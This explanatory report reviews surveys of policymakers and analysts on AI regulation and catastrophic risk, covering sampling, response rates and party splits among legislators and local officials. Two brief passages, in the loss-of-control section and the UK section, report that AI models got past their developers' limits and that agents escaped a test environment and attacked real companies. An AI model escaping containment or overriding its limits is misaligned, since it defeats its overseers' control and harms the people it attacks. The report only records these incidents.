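# Surveys of Policymakers and Policy Analysts on AI Regulation and Catastrophic Risk

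## Who counts as a policy professional, and how are they surveyed?

Surveys of policy professionals on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether governments should regulate AI, which rules respondents would support, and how likely they think AI is to cause a disaster. A policy professional is someone whose job is to make, draft, advise on or analyse public policy, such as a legislator, a member of a legislator's staff, a government official or a think tank analyst. Political scientists call a survey of such people an elite survey, where "elite" means only that the respondents have more influence over policy than the general public.

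The first surveys date from about 2018, and there were very few for some years. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI. In that study, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 local officials, mainly about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. More surveys followed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

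Many surveys already ask AI researchers for their views, but policymakers are worth surveying too because they act on their beliefs about AI, right or wrong. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes this argument from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held in 1976 that many conflicts between states grow out of leaders' misperceptions rather than real clashes of interest.

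### The groups and their power over AI rules

National legislators can pass laws that bind a whole country. The US Congress has used that power sparingly on AI. Its members introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but the country still had no comprehensive AI law at the start of 2025, according to Hatz and colleagues. Congress also has narrower tools. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and in August members of a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on a security incident. In Britain, the government had handed AI to existing regulators by mid-2023, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). This left Members of Parliament (MPs) to scrutinise a policy that ministers had already set.

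State legislators have written much of the AI law in the United States. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, counted 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of them set up study groups, built up state expertise or encouraged the industry; six created new regulation. For example, a 2019 Idaho law let the public inspect the software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and an Illinois law from the same year required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. In 2023 alone, there were 191 state AI bills, and 14 became law.

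Congress could preempt all of these state laws, either by overriding the states' rules on a matter or by forbidding states to make any. It could cancel the Illinois rule on job interviews without replacing it, so a legislator may favour regulating AI and still oppose a federal bill on it. Preemption was under debate in early 2026. Another article in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* series for readers in Congress described President Trump as pushing for a measure that would give certain federal regulators sole authority over AI.

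Local elected officials sit on the governing bodies of counties, municipalities and townships. Their direct power is mostly over their own government's use of AI, and Boston and Santa Cruz County are among those that have adopted policies on such use. They can also influence higher levels of government. Hatz and colleagues point out that Seattle's guidelines helped shape Washington state law.

Legislative staff have no vote, but more than 12,000 aides do most of the daily work of lawmaking in Congress, according to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*. They research and draft bills and advise the members they work for. The group is very mixed. The average congressional aide is 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), but some surveys of "Hill staff" go only to chiefs of staff and other senior aides.

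Executive officials, who run departments and agencies, can change AI policy without a new statute. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and to bring the most advanced AI models into military and intelligence work faster. Security officials may therefore matter more than most legislators on questions of war and catastrophe.

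Think-tank analysts have no formal power. They publish, brief and testify, much as academics do, and such testimony can influence legislators. When Colorado debated limits on facial recognition in 2022, six academics testified, all for the bill, and Jacobson and colleagues think their presence may help explain why Republicans did not unite against it. Many analysts are also former officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed national security specialists, 87 percent of whom had served in the US government at some time. That figure includes both current and former officials, so it does not show how many help make AI rules today.

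### Why policy professionals are hard to survey

Policy professionals are a small group to sample from, whereas a poll of the public can draw on millions of people. The House of Commons has 650 members and the US Congress has 535. Even if a tenth of either body replied, the sample would be too small to support many conclusions about differences within a party.

Usually, far fewer than a tenth of the policy professionals invited to take a survey complete it. When Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2 percent, which they call typical. Two surveys on other subjects suggest that congressional staff respond only a little more often, at around 5 percent. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey* received 441 responses from 8,485 aides contacted in 2017, and the Congressional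 Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) had 138 participants out of more than 2,700 senior aides invited.

A low response rate matters mainly when the people who reply think differently from those who do not. The resulting error is called nonresponse bias. For example, a legislator who has sponsored an AI bill is probably more likely to open an email about AI than a colleague who has never thought about the subject, so the results would overstate the legislature's interest in it. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own survey. Researchers cannot measure the bias directly because they do not have the nonrespondents' views.

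Some surveyors have tried to make their questionnaires quicker to answer. Jacobson and colleagues promised legislators that theirs would take three to five minutes. Hatz and colleagues showed each local official a random part of the questionnaire, for instance five of fifteen policy proposals, so only about a third of the sample answered on any one proposal. By contrast, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for 30 to 50 minutes and offered $150.

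It is not always clear who is answering a survey. Jacobson and colleagues first asked whether the respondent was a state policymaker or a staff member or representative of a policymaker's office, and either could continue. The 129 "legislators" in that study are therefore strictly 129 offices, and each response could give a senator's own opinion, an aide's guess at it, or the aide's own opinion.

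Policy professionals also fear being quoted, because an aide who publicly contradicts her employer, or an official who publicly contradicts the administration, may face consequences. Surveyors therefore promise to publish only aggregate results, and Jacobson and colleagues applied this promise to offices as well as individuals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept all responses confidential and printed a few quotations without names. Confidentiality probably makes answers franker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who took part or comparing a legislator's answers with her votes.

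### Three ways to reach them

Some surveys invite everyone on a list. States publish the names of their legislators, for example, so a surveyor can write to all of them. This keeps the surveyor from picking the respondents and lets anyone calculate the response rate and compare those who answered with the full list. Jacobson and colleagues made this comparison and found that their sample was close to the full list in sex, chamber and length of service, but that 65 percent of the sample was Republican, compared with 54 percent of the list. Legislators still choose whether to respond, though, and the comparison can't show whether respondents differ in traits the list doesn't record, such as interest in AI.

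Some surveys draw names from the list at random. CivicPulse, a non-profit organisation that surveys state and local officials for researchers, collected separate random samples in 2022 and 2023 for Hatz and colleagues, covering officials in places with more than 1,000 residents. A margin of error has its usual meaning only for a random sample. It is the range around a percentage within which the true figure probably lies if chance in drawing the sample is the only source of error. The Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group gave a margin of 4.5 points for its staff survey, but it had invited everybody, and the 441 who answered were volunteers, so the margin leaves out any error that came from their having volunteered.

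Surveyors usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more and others less until the sample matches the population on known traits. If a sample has too many Republicans, for example, each Republican's answer counts for a little less. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody has measured. CivicPulse calculated weights from the size of each official's community, the share of its residents with a college degree and the county's vote for Biden in 2020, but the plain percentages in the study by Hatz and colleagues are unweighted.

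Some polling companies keep a **standing panel** of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. Surveying a panel is fast, and if the same people answer each time, it shows who has changed their mind. But people who agree to join a panel may differ from those who refuse. It is often hard to learn whether a poll of politicians used a panel. For example, YouGov, a British polling company, surveyed 108 MPs online in May 2023 for Appraise, which calls them representative of the Commons but doesn't say how YouGov recruited them.

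Readers can easily mistake repeated polls of congressional staff for panels, which question the same people each time. The firm LSG runs one such poll, *The Canvass*, with the news outlet Punchbowl News. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) reports that the poll questioned senior aides five times in 2025 and, in five other months, senior figures on "K Street", meaning Washington's lobbying trade, a group that includes think tanks. AI is one topic among many, and one edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* covers it in the same question as aviation, the farm bill and border funding. The number of aides varies, from 118 in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill February 2024 Edition* (2024) to 85 in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025). Unless the same aides answered both times, a shift between rounds may come from new respondents rather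 than changed opinions. Less is known about Capitol Pulse, a survey of congressional aides by an organisation called CNCT. HillFaith reported percentages from it without giving the number of respondents, the dates or the recruitment method.

**Recruitment through professional networks.** No public list exists of people who know about both AI and nuclear command, and intelligence officials are unlikely to answer a stranger's email. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, therefore recruited respondents through its professional contacts. This produced a convenience sample, made up of people IST could reach rather than people drawn at random from a list. IST also used snowball recruitment, in which early respondents suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview.

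That is a response rate of nearly a third, many times the state legislators' rate, but it does not make the sample more representative. Acquaintances are more likely to respond, and they tend to share interests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people who regard AI as an important policy issue. The foreword to the same report, by the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive Philip Reiner, describes the sample size as designed to keep the group from leaning too far either way. But a larger sample only reduces chance error and does not correct bias in who was invited.

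| Survey | Population | Date | Respondents | Recruitment | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | US state legislators and their offices, 44 states | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 129 | Email to all 7,355 on a list | No specific funding |
| Hatz and colleagues | US county, municipal and township elected officials | May–June 2022; May–June 2023 | 524; 504 | Separate random samples by CivicPulse | Academic study |
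| Appraise | UK MPs | May 2023 | 108 | Online poll by YouGov | Appraise |
| *The Canvass* (Punchbowl News) | Senior US congressional staff | Repeated; for example February 2024 and November 2025 | 118; 85 | Online poll by LSG | Punchbowl News and LSG |
| Capitol Pulse (HillFaith) | US congressional aides | Two AI surveys, one reported in February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | CNCT |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security practitioners and experts | April–July 2026 | 111 | Professional networks and snowball recruitment | IST, with support from the Future of Life Institute |

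The last column also matters because a sponsor's interests can affect which questions a survey contains. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the IST survey, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing suggests that this one did.

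### Catastrophe, extinction and loss of control

Some of the questions are about catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills very many people. There is no agreed number of deaths, so each survey sets its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* uses a threshold of at least 10 million.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. This is a far higher threshold than ten million deaths. A disaster on that scale would be terrible, but it would kill roughly one in eight hundred people now alive and need not threaten the survival of the species.

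Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control, regardless of how many people die. The Institute for Security and Technology asked about a strict version, in which humans have no way to regain control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount how several AI models got past their developers' limits and acted on real computer systems in July and August 2026. Most people would call that a loss of control, but it meets the strict definition only if nobody could have stopped the models. A catastrophe can also happen without any loss of control. For example, a terrorist group could use an AI system that follows its instructions to help design a pathogen.

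## What do national and state legislators say about regulating AI?

Most legislators who have answered surveys about AI want governments to regulate it. They agree much less on which rules to adopt, how binding to make them, and whether federal or state lawmakers should write them. Few surveyors have asked legislators these questions. The most detailed survey predates ChatGPT, and the newest is a poll of 40 people in Ohio.

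### US state legislators in 2021 and 2022

In the winter of 2021–22, 129 legislative offices from 44 states answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey. No office responded from California or Texas, the two most populous states, or from Delaware, Indiana, Nevada or New Jersey.

Respondents first read a short description of AI, with examples such as skin cancer diagnosis, spam filters and predictions of online purchases. It listed self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, social media algorithms and industrial robots as important issues. It did not mention chatbots, so the answers concern a narrower and less capable technology than the one legislators face today.

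Support fell as the proposals became more specific. Ninety-six percent of respondents agreed that AI should be carefully managed, which could mean anything from a voluntary code to a ban. When Jacobson and colleagues asked them to choose between saying it was too soon to regulate AI and saying the risks of waiting were too large, 65 percent wanted to start regulating now.

The questionnaire also listed ten kinds of legislation, and respondents ticked those they would support or would like to see introduced in their own state. Privacy legislation came first, at 64 percent, followed by a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, at 45 percent. The other eight, which included rules on facial recognition, deepfakes and the use of algorithms in hiring, were each ticked by 45 percent or fewer.

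If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them wanted to start regulating AI but did not tick mandatory risk assessments. They may not have opposed such assessments, since a legislator might also leave a box empty because she has no opinion or is reading quickly. Some of the drop from 96 to 45 percent probably comes from the switch to a tick list rather than from doubts about the laws.

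Most of the legislators had never voted on AI, but 73 percent chose the statement that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. The other option was that its benefits for innovation are tremendous and the risks will not be too hard to deal with.

### Where the parties agreed and where they split

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to the broad questions. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called social and ethical risks a major concern, while 70 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported privacy legislation. The difference between the parties on whether to start regulating now was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

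The parties differed much more over how binding the rules should be. Jacobson and colleagues offered three options:

- Companies regulate their own behaviour, with little government oversight.
- Governments monitor, oversee and offer incentives, but do not formally regulate.
- Governments step in and regulate AI formally.

Among Democrats, 67 percent chose formal regulation and the rest chose monitoring. Among Republicans, 38 percent chose formal regulation, 53 percent chose monitoring, and 8 percent chose self-regulation.

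The sample contained roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If the sample were random, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 18 points between groups of that size, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation is very likely real. The nine-point gap on privacy legislation could easily be due to chance in who replied.

These figures also cast some doubt on the finding that 65 percent wanted to start regulating now. Across both parties, just under half of the sample chose formal regulation, so a good number of legislators must have said both that regulation should start now and that governments should not formally regulate. They apparently counted monitoring and incentives as regulation, which many advocates of AI regulation would not.

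Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support more government capacity and expertise in AI (p = 0.002), and they were much less supportive of admitting more highly skilled immigrants in science and engineering. There was no such gap on funding for AI research. A Republican who thinks AI is risky may still not want a larger state agency to deal with it, which matters because an agency without technical staff can hardly enforce a complicated rule.

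Views on particular uses of AI varied just as much. For each of five uses, legislators read an argument for and an argument against, then said whether the risks outweighed the benefits. The following shares thought the risks were greater.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Recommendations of products, news and social media content | 53% | 48% |
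| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The parties differed most on the military and the police, where they had disagreed since long before AI. They hardly differed on content recommendations and self-driving cars. Legislators without a settled party line on AI seem to have followed their party's line on whatever older issue the question reminded them of.

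Republicans and Democrats also differed over whose advice to take on AI policy. When asked to rank seven sources, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did, by a full standard deviation. Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, to international bodies and, on AI policy in general, to academics. On social and ethical questions, though, both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second on average.

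Jacobson and colleagues then analysed these answers using principal component analysis, which reduces many related answers to a few underlying scales. The analysis covered the 91 respondents who had answered all twelve questions it used. The main scale ran from favouring innovation to favouring ethics and regulation. It accounted for 54 percent of the variation and had little relation to party. A second scale, which accounted for 21 percent, was related to both party and the wish to hear from the public.

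They conclude that a cross-party coalition was possible at the time, built on shared worry about risks. They also warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus", since a Democrat may back a disclosure rule as a first step towards stricter law while a Republican backs it in the hope of preventing stricter law. The bills they studied alongside the survey partly support this reading, but the survey alone cannot confirm it because nobody asked legislators why they favoured a measure.

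### British MPs in 2023

YouGov polled 108 MPs for Appraise from 3 to 31 May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. The government planned to leave AI to existing regulators, but only 6 percent of the MPs believed that these regulators had the skills and expertise to regulate it, and 69 percent had no confidence in them, according to Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*.

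The party figures were almost the same, at 7 percent of Conservatives and 6 percent of Labour members. Six percent of the 108 MPs polled is only six or seven people. If the sample matched the Commons of the time, the party percentages represent about four Conservatives and two Labour members. A poll this small could not detect a modest difference between the parties on such a question, but it does show that doubt was also widespread among Conservatives, who were judging their own government's policy.

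The published results do not show what MPs with low confidence in regulators wanted instead. One member might have wanted a new AI regulator, another might have wanted more money and staff for the existing ones, and a third might have thought that no public body could keep up.

MPs were more hopeful about the technology itself. Appraise reported that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 27 percent felt pessimistic, though only 23 percent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Even in a truly random sample of the Commons, the 44 percent figure would have a margin of error of almost nine points, so optimists probably outnumbered pessimists, but not necessarily by much.

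MPs were optimistic about AI but still wanted caution. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reported that 60 percent put safety first in the rollout of AI, while 14 percent put innovation and growth first. It also reported that 45 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, while 22 percent disagreed.

Like the state legislators, MPs were more comfortable with some uses of AI than others. In Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*, 57 percent were comfortable with AI filtering email for spam and fraud, while 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content and 46 percent with AI decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums. MPs were split on AI removing harmful content, with 38 percent uncomfortable, 30 percent comfortable and 32 percent neither or unsure. They agreed more about who would gain from AI. Only 9 percent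 expected its effects to be spread fairly across society, and 63 percent did not.

Appraise, which sponsored the poll, had a stake in the results. It is a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy, and its founders used the poll to call for a broad public debate informed by experts. A finding that MPs neither understand AI nor trust the regulators makes its members' services look more necessary. This is no reason to doubt YouGov's percentages, but it may have affected which questions the poll included and which answers made the headlines.

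James Boyd-Wallis, one of the founders, told Information Age that too much focus on "long-term fear factors" could distract from AI's present benefits and harms, such as bias in police facial recognition. The published questions fit that view, dealing with jobs, fairness, the speed of development and everyday uses of AI.

### What has changed since those surveys

The two sets of results record what legislators thought in the winter of 2021–22 and in May 2023, so they are too old to cite as current opinion.

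AI has gone from a rare subject to a routine one in state legislatures. State legislators introduced about 150 AI bills in the four years from 2019 to 2022, according to Jacobson and colleagues. In 2026, they introduced more than 150 in two weeks, across 19 states, according to LexisNexis' *States continue to focus on AI early in 2026* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes limited government in state legislatures, counted more than 1,000 bills in 2025, of which 118 became law, according to Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation*. Trackers define an AI bill differently, but those differences could not explain an increase this large. Many legislators who had only a vague impression of AI in 2021 have since had to vote on it.

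State legislators also face the question of whether states should regulate AI at all, which the 2021 questionnaire left out. A ten-year federal moratorium on state and local AI rules was proposed in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which represents state legislatures in Washington, strongly opposed it, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order against state regulation on 11 December 2025. Republican state legislators who favour light rules must now decide whether they would prefer strict state rules or loose federal ones.

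The parties have probably moved further apart as well. Jacobson and colleagues say the early agreement has been fading since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and bills more demanding. The small party gaps in their survey are therefore the results most likely to be out of date.

Britain's July 2024 general election replaced about half of the MPs and brought Labour to power. The country still has no general AI law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes growing alarm in Parliament after AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked real companies in the summer of 2026.

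In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, reported that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release, and it called for a single AI regulator. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* quotes its chairman, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, asking for a body "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". The MPs of 2023 doubted regulators' skills, but this committee is concerned about their lack of legal powers, which hiring experts wouldn't fix. The committee's view comes from an inquiry by a few members, so it doesn't show how many MPs agree.

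### Newer polls of legislators

A newer poll of MPs covers only copyright. The polling company Savanta (2025) questioned 107 MPs between 7 February and 13 March 2025 for the Publishers Association, which represents British publishers. Savanta weighted the answers by party, region, length of service and the size of each MP's majority.

Large majorities of MPs supported the publishers' position. Knowledgespeak's *MPs call for AI transparency and fair compensation for copyright content* (2025) reports that 92 percent of MPs said AI developers should tell authors and publishers which works they had used to train their models (95 percent of Labour members and 82 percent of Conservatives). Fair compensation had 86 percent support, and 79 percent wanted payment for past infringements too.

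Mandatory disclosure is a specific rule, but it had about as much support among MPs as "careful management" had among American state legislators, so support does not always shrink as proposals become more detailed. MPs may have favored disclosure because they can name the victims of copyright infringement and because the rule sounds inexpensive. The survey's sponsor also stood to gain from the answers, since its members would receive the compensation.

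MPs were less sure about the drawbacks of these rules. Forty-seven percent disagreed that transparency requirements could hold back technological progress, while 26 percent saw them as a possible obstacle. On compensation, 45 percent thought it might raise the cost of developing AI and slow it down. Some MPs must therefore have backed payment to authors even though they thought it might slow AI development, which makes these answers more informative than the 92 percent figure.

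**Ohio.** The most recent poll of American legislators comes from Ohio, where the Gongwer-Werth Legislative Opinion Poll regularly surveys members of the General Assembly anonymously. A survey on 2 March 2026 asked six questions about AI, and 40 members replied, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. That is about 30 percent of the assembly's 132 seats, a far higher response rate than the national survey's 2 percent, but still a small sample.

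Axios reported the results on regulation as percentages of each party, without the number of respondents in each. With 40 respondents in total, only a split of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans produces all of the published percentages.

| Who should regulate AI? | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 73% (11 people) | 28% (7 people) |
| The states | 7% (1 person) | 40% (10 people) |
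| Undecided | 20% (3 people) | 24% (6 people) |
| Nobody | 0% | 8% (2 people) |

The 7 percent of Democrats who wanted state regulation represents one member. If that member had not responded on 2 March, the figure would have been zero, and one more Democrat with the same view would have roughly doubled it. Each Republican accounts for four percentage points of the Republican results.

The poll is still informative. The gap on federal regulation, 11 of 15 Democrats compared with 7 of 25 Republicans, would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the parties agreed. Only two of the 40 respondents rejected regulation altogether, which fits the earlier finding that the parties disagree more about the kind of regulation than about the need for it.

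The direction of the split is a little surprising because a Republican president was trying to restrain state AI laws at the time, although Republicans usually favour leaving matters to the states. Ohio's Republican legislators may have been defending their own powers. The Democrats' answer does not show support for preemption, because the published options did not distinguish a federal AI law from a federal ban on state rules.

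Many respondents were undecided on much of the poll. Thirty-eight percent were undecided about whether government should use AI more in its own operations, and 39 percent were undecided about pupils using it for schoolwork. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work and thought it made them more efficient. Only one respondent (3 percent) said that people should avoid AI.

### Congress and the European Parliament

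Nobody appears to have published a poll of members of Congress about AI in 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is a database of public statements and AI bills from as many members as possible, which a reporter compiled for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Democrats mostly wanted more guardrails, and Republicans mostly favoured a hands-off approach. Seth Magaziner, a House Democrat elected in 2022, said that much of the cooperation between the parties on AI had "ground to a halt" during his time in Congress.

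Public statements have one advantage over an anonymous poll, because members have put their names to them. But politicians speak in public for many reasons, such as pleasing party leaders or donors, and members without a clear view tend to keep quiet. A database of statements will therefore make Congress look more decided, and probably more divided, than a confidential survey would. In the Ohio poll, where members answered anonymously, about a fifth of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans were undecided about who should regulate AI.

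Polls of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are missing too, although their votes are on record. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records an important vote in which MEPs backed changes to the EU's AI law by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The package delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. MEPs who cared only about the ban or only about relief for business would have voted yes, so the majority is weak evidence of how strictly MEPs want to regulate AI.

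Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises their finding that the main narratives hardly changed, even after the release of ChatGPT. However, official documents pass through committees and negotiations, so they may not show whether individual members changed their minds.

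### Has anyone asked legislators about extinction?

No published result from these polls of national and state legislators measures belief that AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The full questionnaire by Jacobson and colleagues has no question about it. The closest item, on autonomous weapons, mentions the worry that they could lead to "a reckless arms race". When legislators in these polls said that AI was risky, they may have been thinking of privacy, bias or lost jobs.

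ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has asked British politicians to sign a statement on extinction risk that calls for regulation. More than 100 had signed by December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. They included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among them were Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

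Unlike a poll, which is meant to measure existing views, a signature campaign is meant to persuade people. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes the method as a funnel. About three staff members, who started with no contacts in the British Parliament, won many of the signatures in meetings with politicians. The bodies whose members could sign have well over 1,500 seats in total, so 100 signatures come from a small minority. Some of the other politicians disagree, some never got a meeting and some dislike signing things. The list therefore shows the minimum number of politicians willing to endorse the warning publicly, but it can't be used to estimate the share who believe it.

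Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told the newspaper that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers. He has a reason to say this, because it makes his campaign look necessary, but the claim is plausible. If he is right, lawmakers' answers to a poll question about extinction would be hard to interpret, because many would be making up an opinion on the spot.

Campaigners have also shaped what Parliament hears about the subject. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, for helping to prepare the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). ControlAI contributed to an amendment that a cross-party group of MPs tabled to a cyber security bill in March 2026. It also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced, according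 to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Sobel's bill would prohibit anyone from developing or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. It defines such systems by their ability to seriously damage the country's security. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had backed calls for a ban by September 2026. The Commons is due to debate the bill on 13 November 2026, but Mondaq expects it to go little further, because it lacks government support and bills from individual members rarely become law. MPs therefore risk less by backing it than by backing a government bill, since they are unlikely ever to have to answer for its effects.

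## Did the arrival of ChatGPT change local officials' views?

In the two-wave survey by Hatz and colleagues, support for AI regulation among local elected officials in the United States rose from 56 percent in mid-2022 to 74 percent in mid-2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway between the two waves. The rise is too large to be sampling error, but it is much harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused it.

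### Local officials before ChatGPT

The closest thing to a baseline is an older survey about particular uses of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, analysed answers that CivicPulse collected from 690 local officials in October 2020, of whom 555 finished the questionnaire. Officials supported autonomous vehicles more than autonomous surgery. Those who had used ridesharing apps before the pandemic were significantly more supportive of autonomous vehicles than those who had not, but the apps may not be the reason, since people who try new services early may already like new technology.

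Local officials, like the state legislators in 2021–22, were therefore already judging each use of AI separately. But Horowitz and Kahn asked whether officials approved of certain uses, while Hatz and colleagues asked how AI would affect society and which policies would help, so we can't measure a change since 2020 by comparing their answers.

### How the two waves worked

CivicPulse drew a new random sample for each wave, with 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and asked both groups the same substantive questions.

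About 63 percent of the officials served municipalities, 23 percent townships and 14 percent counties. Hatz and colleagues counted 57 percent as Republicans and 36 percent as Democrats, after sorting many independents by the party they leaned towards or by their ideology.

Each official saw only a third of the policies, so about 170 people per wave answered about any one policy. With groups that small, chance alone can easily produce a ten-point difference between waves. The general question on regulation went to everyone, so that result is much more precise.

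The percentages below are unweighted, but Hatz and colleagues weighted their regressions, which separate the effect of the year from the effects of party, age and other traits. They filled in missing answers by multiple imputation, which predicts each missing answer many times from the person's other answers so that the analysis accounts for the uncertainty in the predictions.

### What officials expected from AI

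Hatz and colleagues asked officials what effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. Across both waves, 83 percent expected more surveillance, 69 percent more misinformation, 64 percent worse data privacy and security, and 59 percent more political polarisation. Fifty-six percent thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, and 53 percent thought it would weaken American democracy.

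Forty-nine percent expected worse mental health, and the same share expected more international conflict. Forty-eight percent expected fewer jobs in their own community, while 17 percent expected more. Forty-one percent expected incomes to fall, and 22 percent expected them to rise.

A majority of officials expected benefits in only two areas, innovation (62 percent) and local transport and infrastructure (51 percent). Thirty-eight percent expected AI to make the national economy grow, while 24 percent expected AI to shrink it.

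Hatz and colleagues report that 38 percent of officials expected inequality to decrease and 10 percent expected it to increase. They later write that officials worry about rising inequality, so they probably reversed the two figures.

Many officials had no view. On bias and discrimination, 21 percent did not know and 28 percent were neutral. Fifty-four percent did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Fifty-seven percent thought it unlikely that their local government would face such decisions in the next few years, while 34 percent thought it likely.

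### Support for particular policies

Across both waves, 64 percent of officials agreed that government should regulate AI, 16 percent disagreed, and 19 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials also rated how strongly they agreed that each of fifteen federal policies would benefit the country, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

The party gap in this table is how many points higher Democrats were than Republicans in 2022. It is double the published coefficient because Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2. The last column shows the change among Democrats, with a 95 percent interval in brackets.

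| Policy | Both waves together | Party gap, 2022 | Change, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% agree | 0.37 | +0.06 (−0.21 to 0.32) |
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 76% agree | 0.56 | −0.01 (−0.28 to 0.26) |
| Rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair | 72% agree | 0.61 | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.37) |
| Stronger antitrust policy | 58% agree | 0.72 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) |
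| Stricter rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 55% agree | 0.79 | +0.31 (−0.05 to 0.66) |
| Bias audits for AI in hiring and promotion | 52% agree | 0.77 | +0.03 (−0.31 to 0.37) |
| Immigration reform for AI developers | No majority reported | 0.63 | −0.13 (−0.49 to 0.23) |
| Higher corporate income taxes | No majority reported | 1.32 | +0.04 (−0.27 to 0.35) |
| Subsidies for semiconductors and AI hardware | No majority reported | 0.52 | +0.27 (−0.03 to 0.57) |
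| Stronger social safety net | No majority reported | 1.11 | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) |
| Tax on companies' use of robots | No majority reported | 0.60 | +0.08 (−0.26 to 0.42) |
| Federal rules on local governments' AI | No majority reported | 0.64 | −0.13 (−0.46 to 0.20) |
| Wage subsidies where wages fall | More disagree than agree | 1.28 | +0.06 (−0.23 to 0.35) |
| Ban on police use of facial recognition | More disagree than agree | 0.26 | −0.09 (−0.44 to 0.26) |
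| Universal basic income | 58% disagree | 1.72 | −0.06 (−0.40 to 0.27) |

Democrats and Republicans differed significantly on thirteen of the fifteen policies, all except data privacy and facial recognition. The largest gaps were over basic income, corporate taxes, wage subsidies and the safety net, which the parties argued about long before these policies became part of the AI debate.

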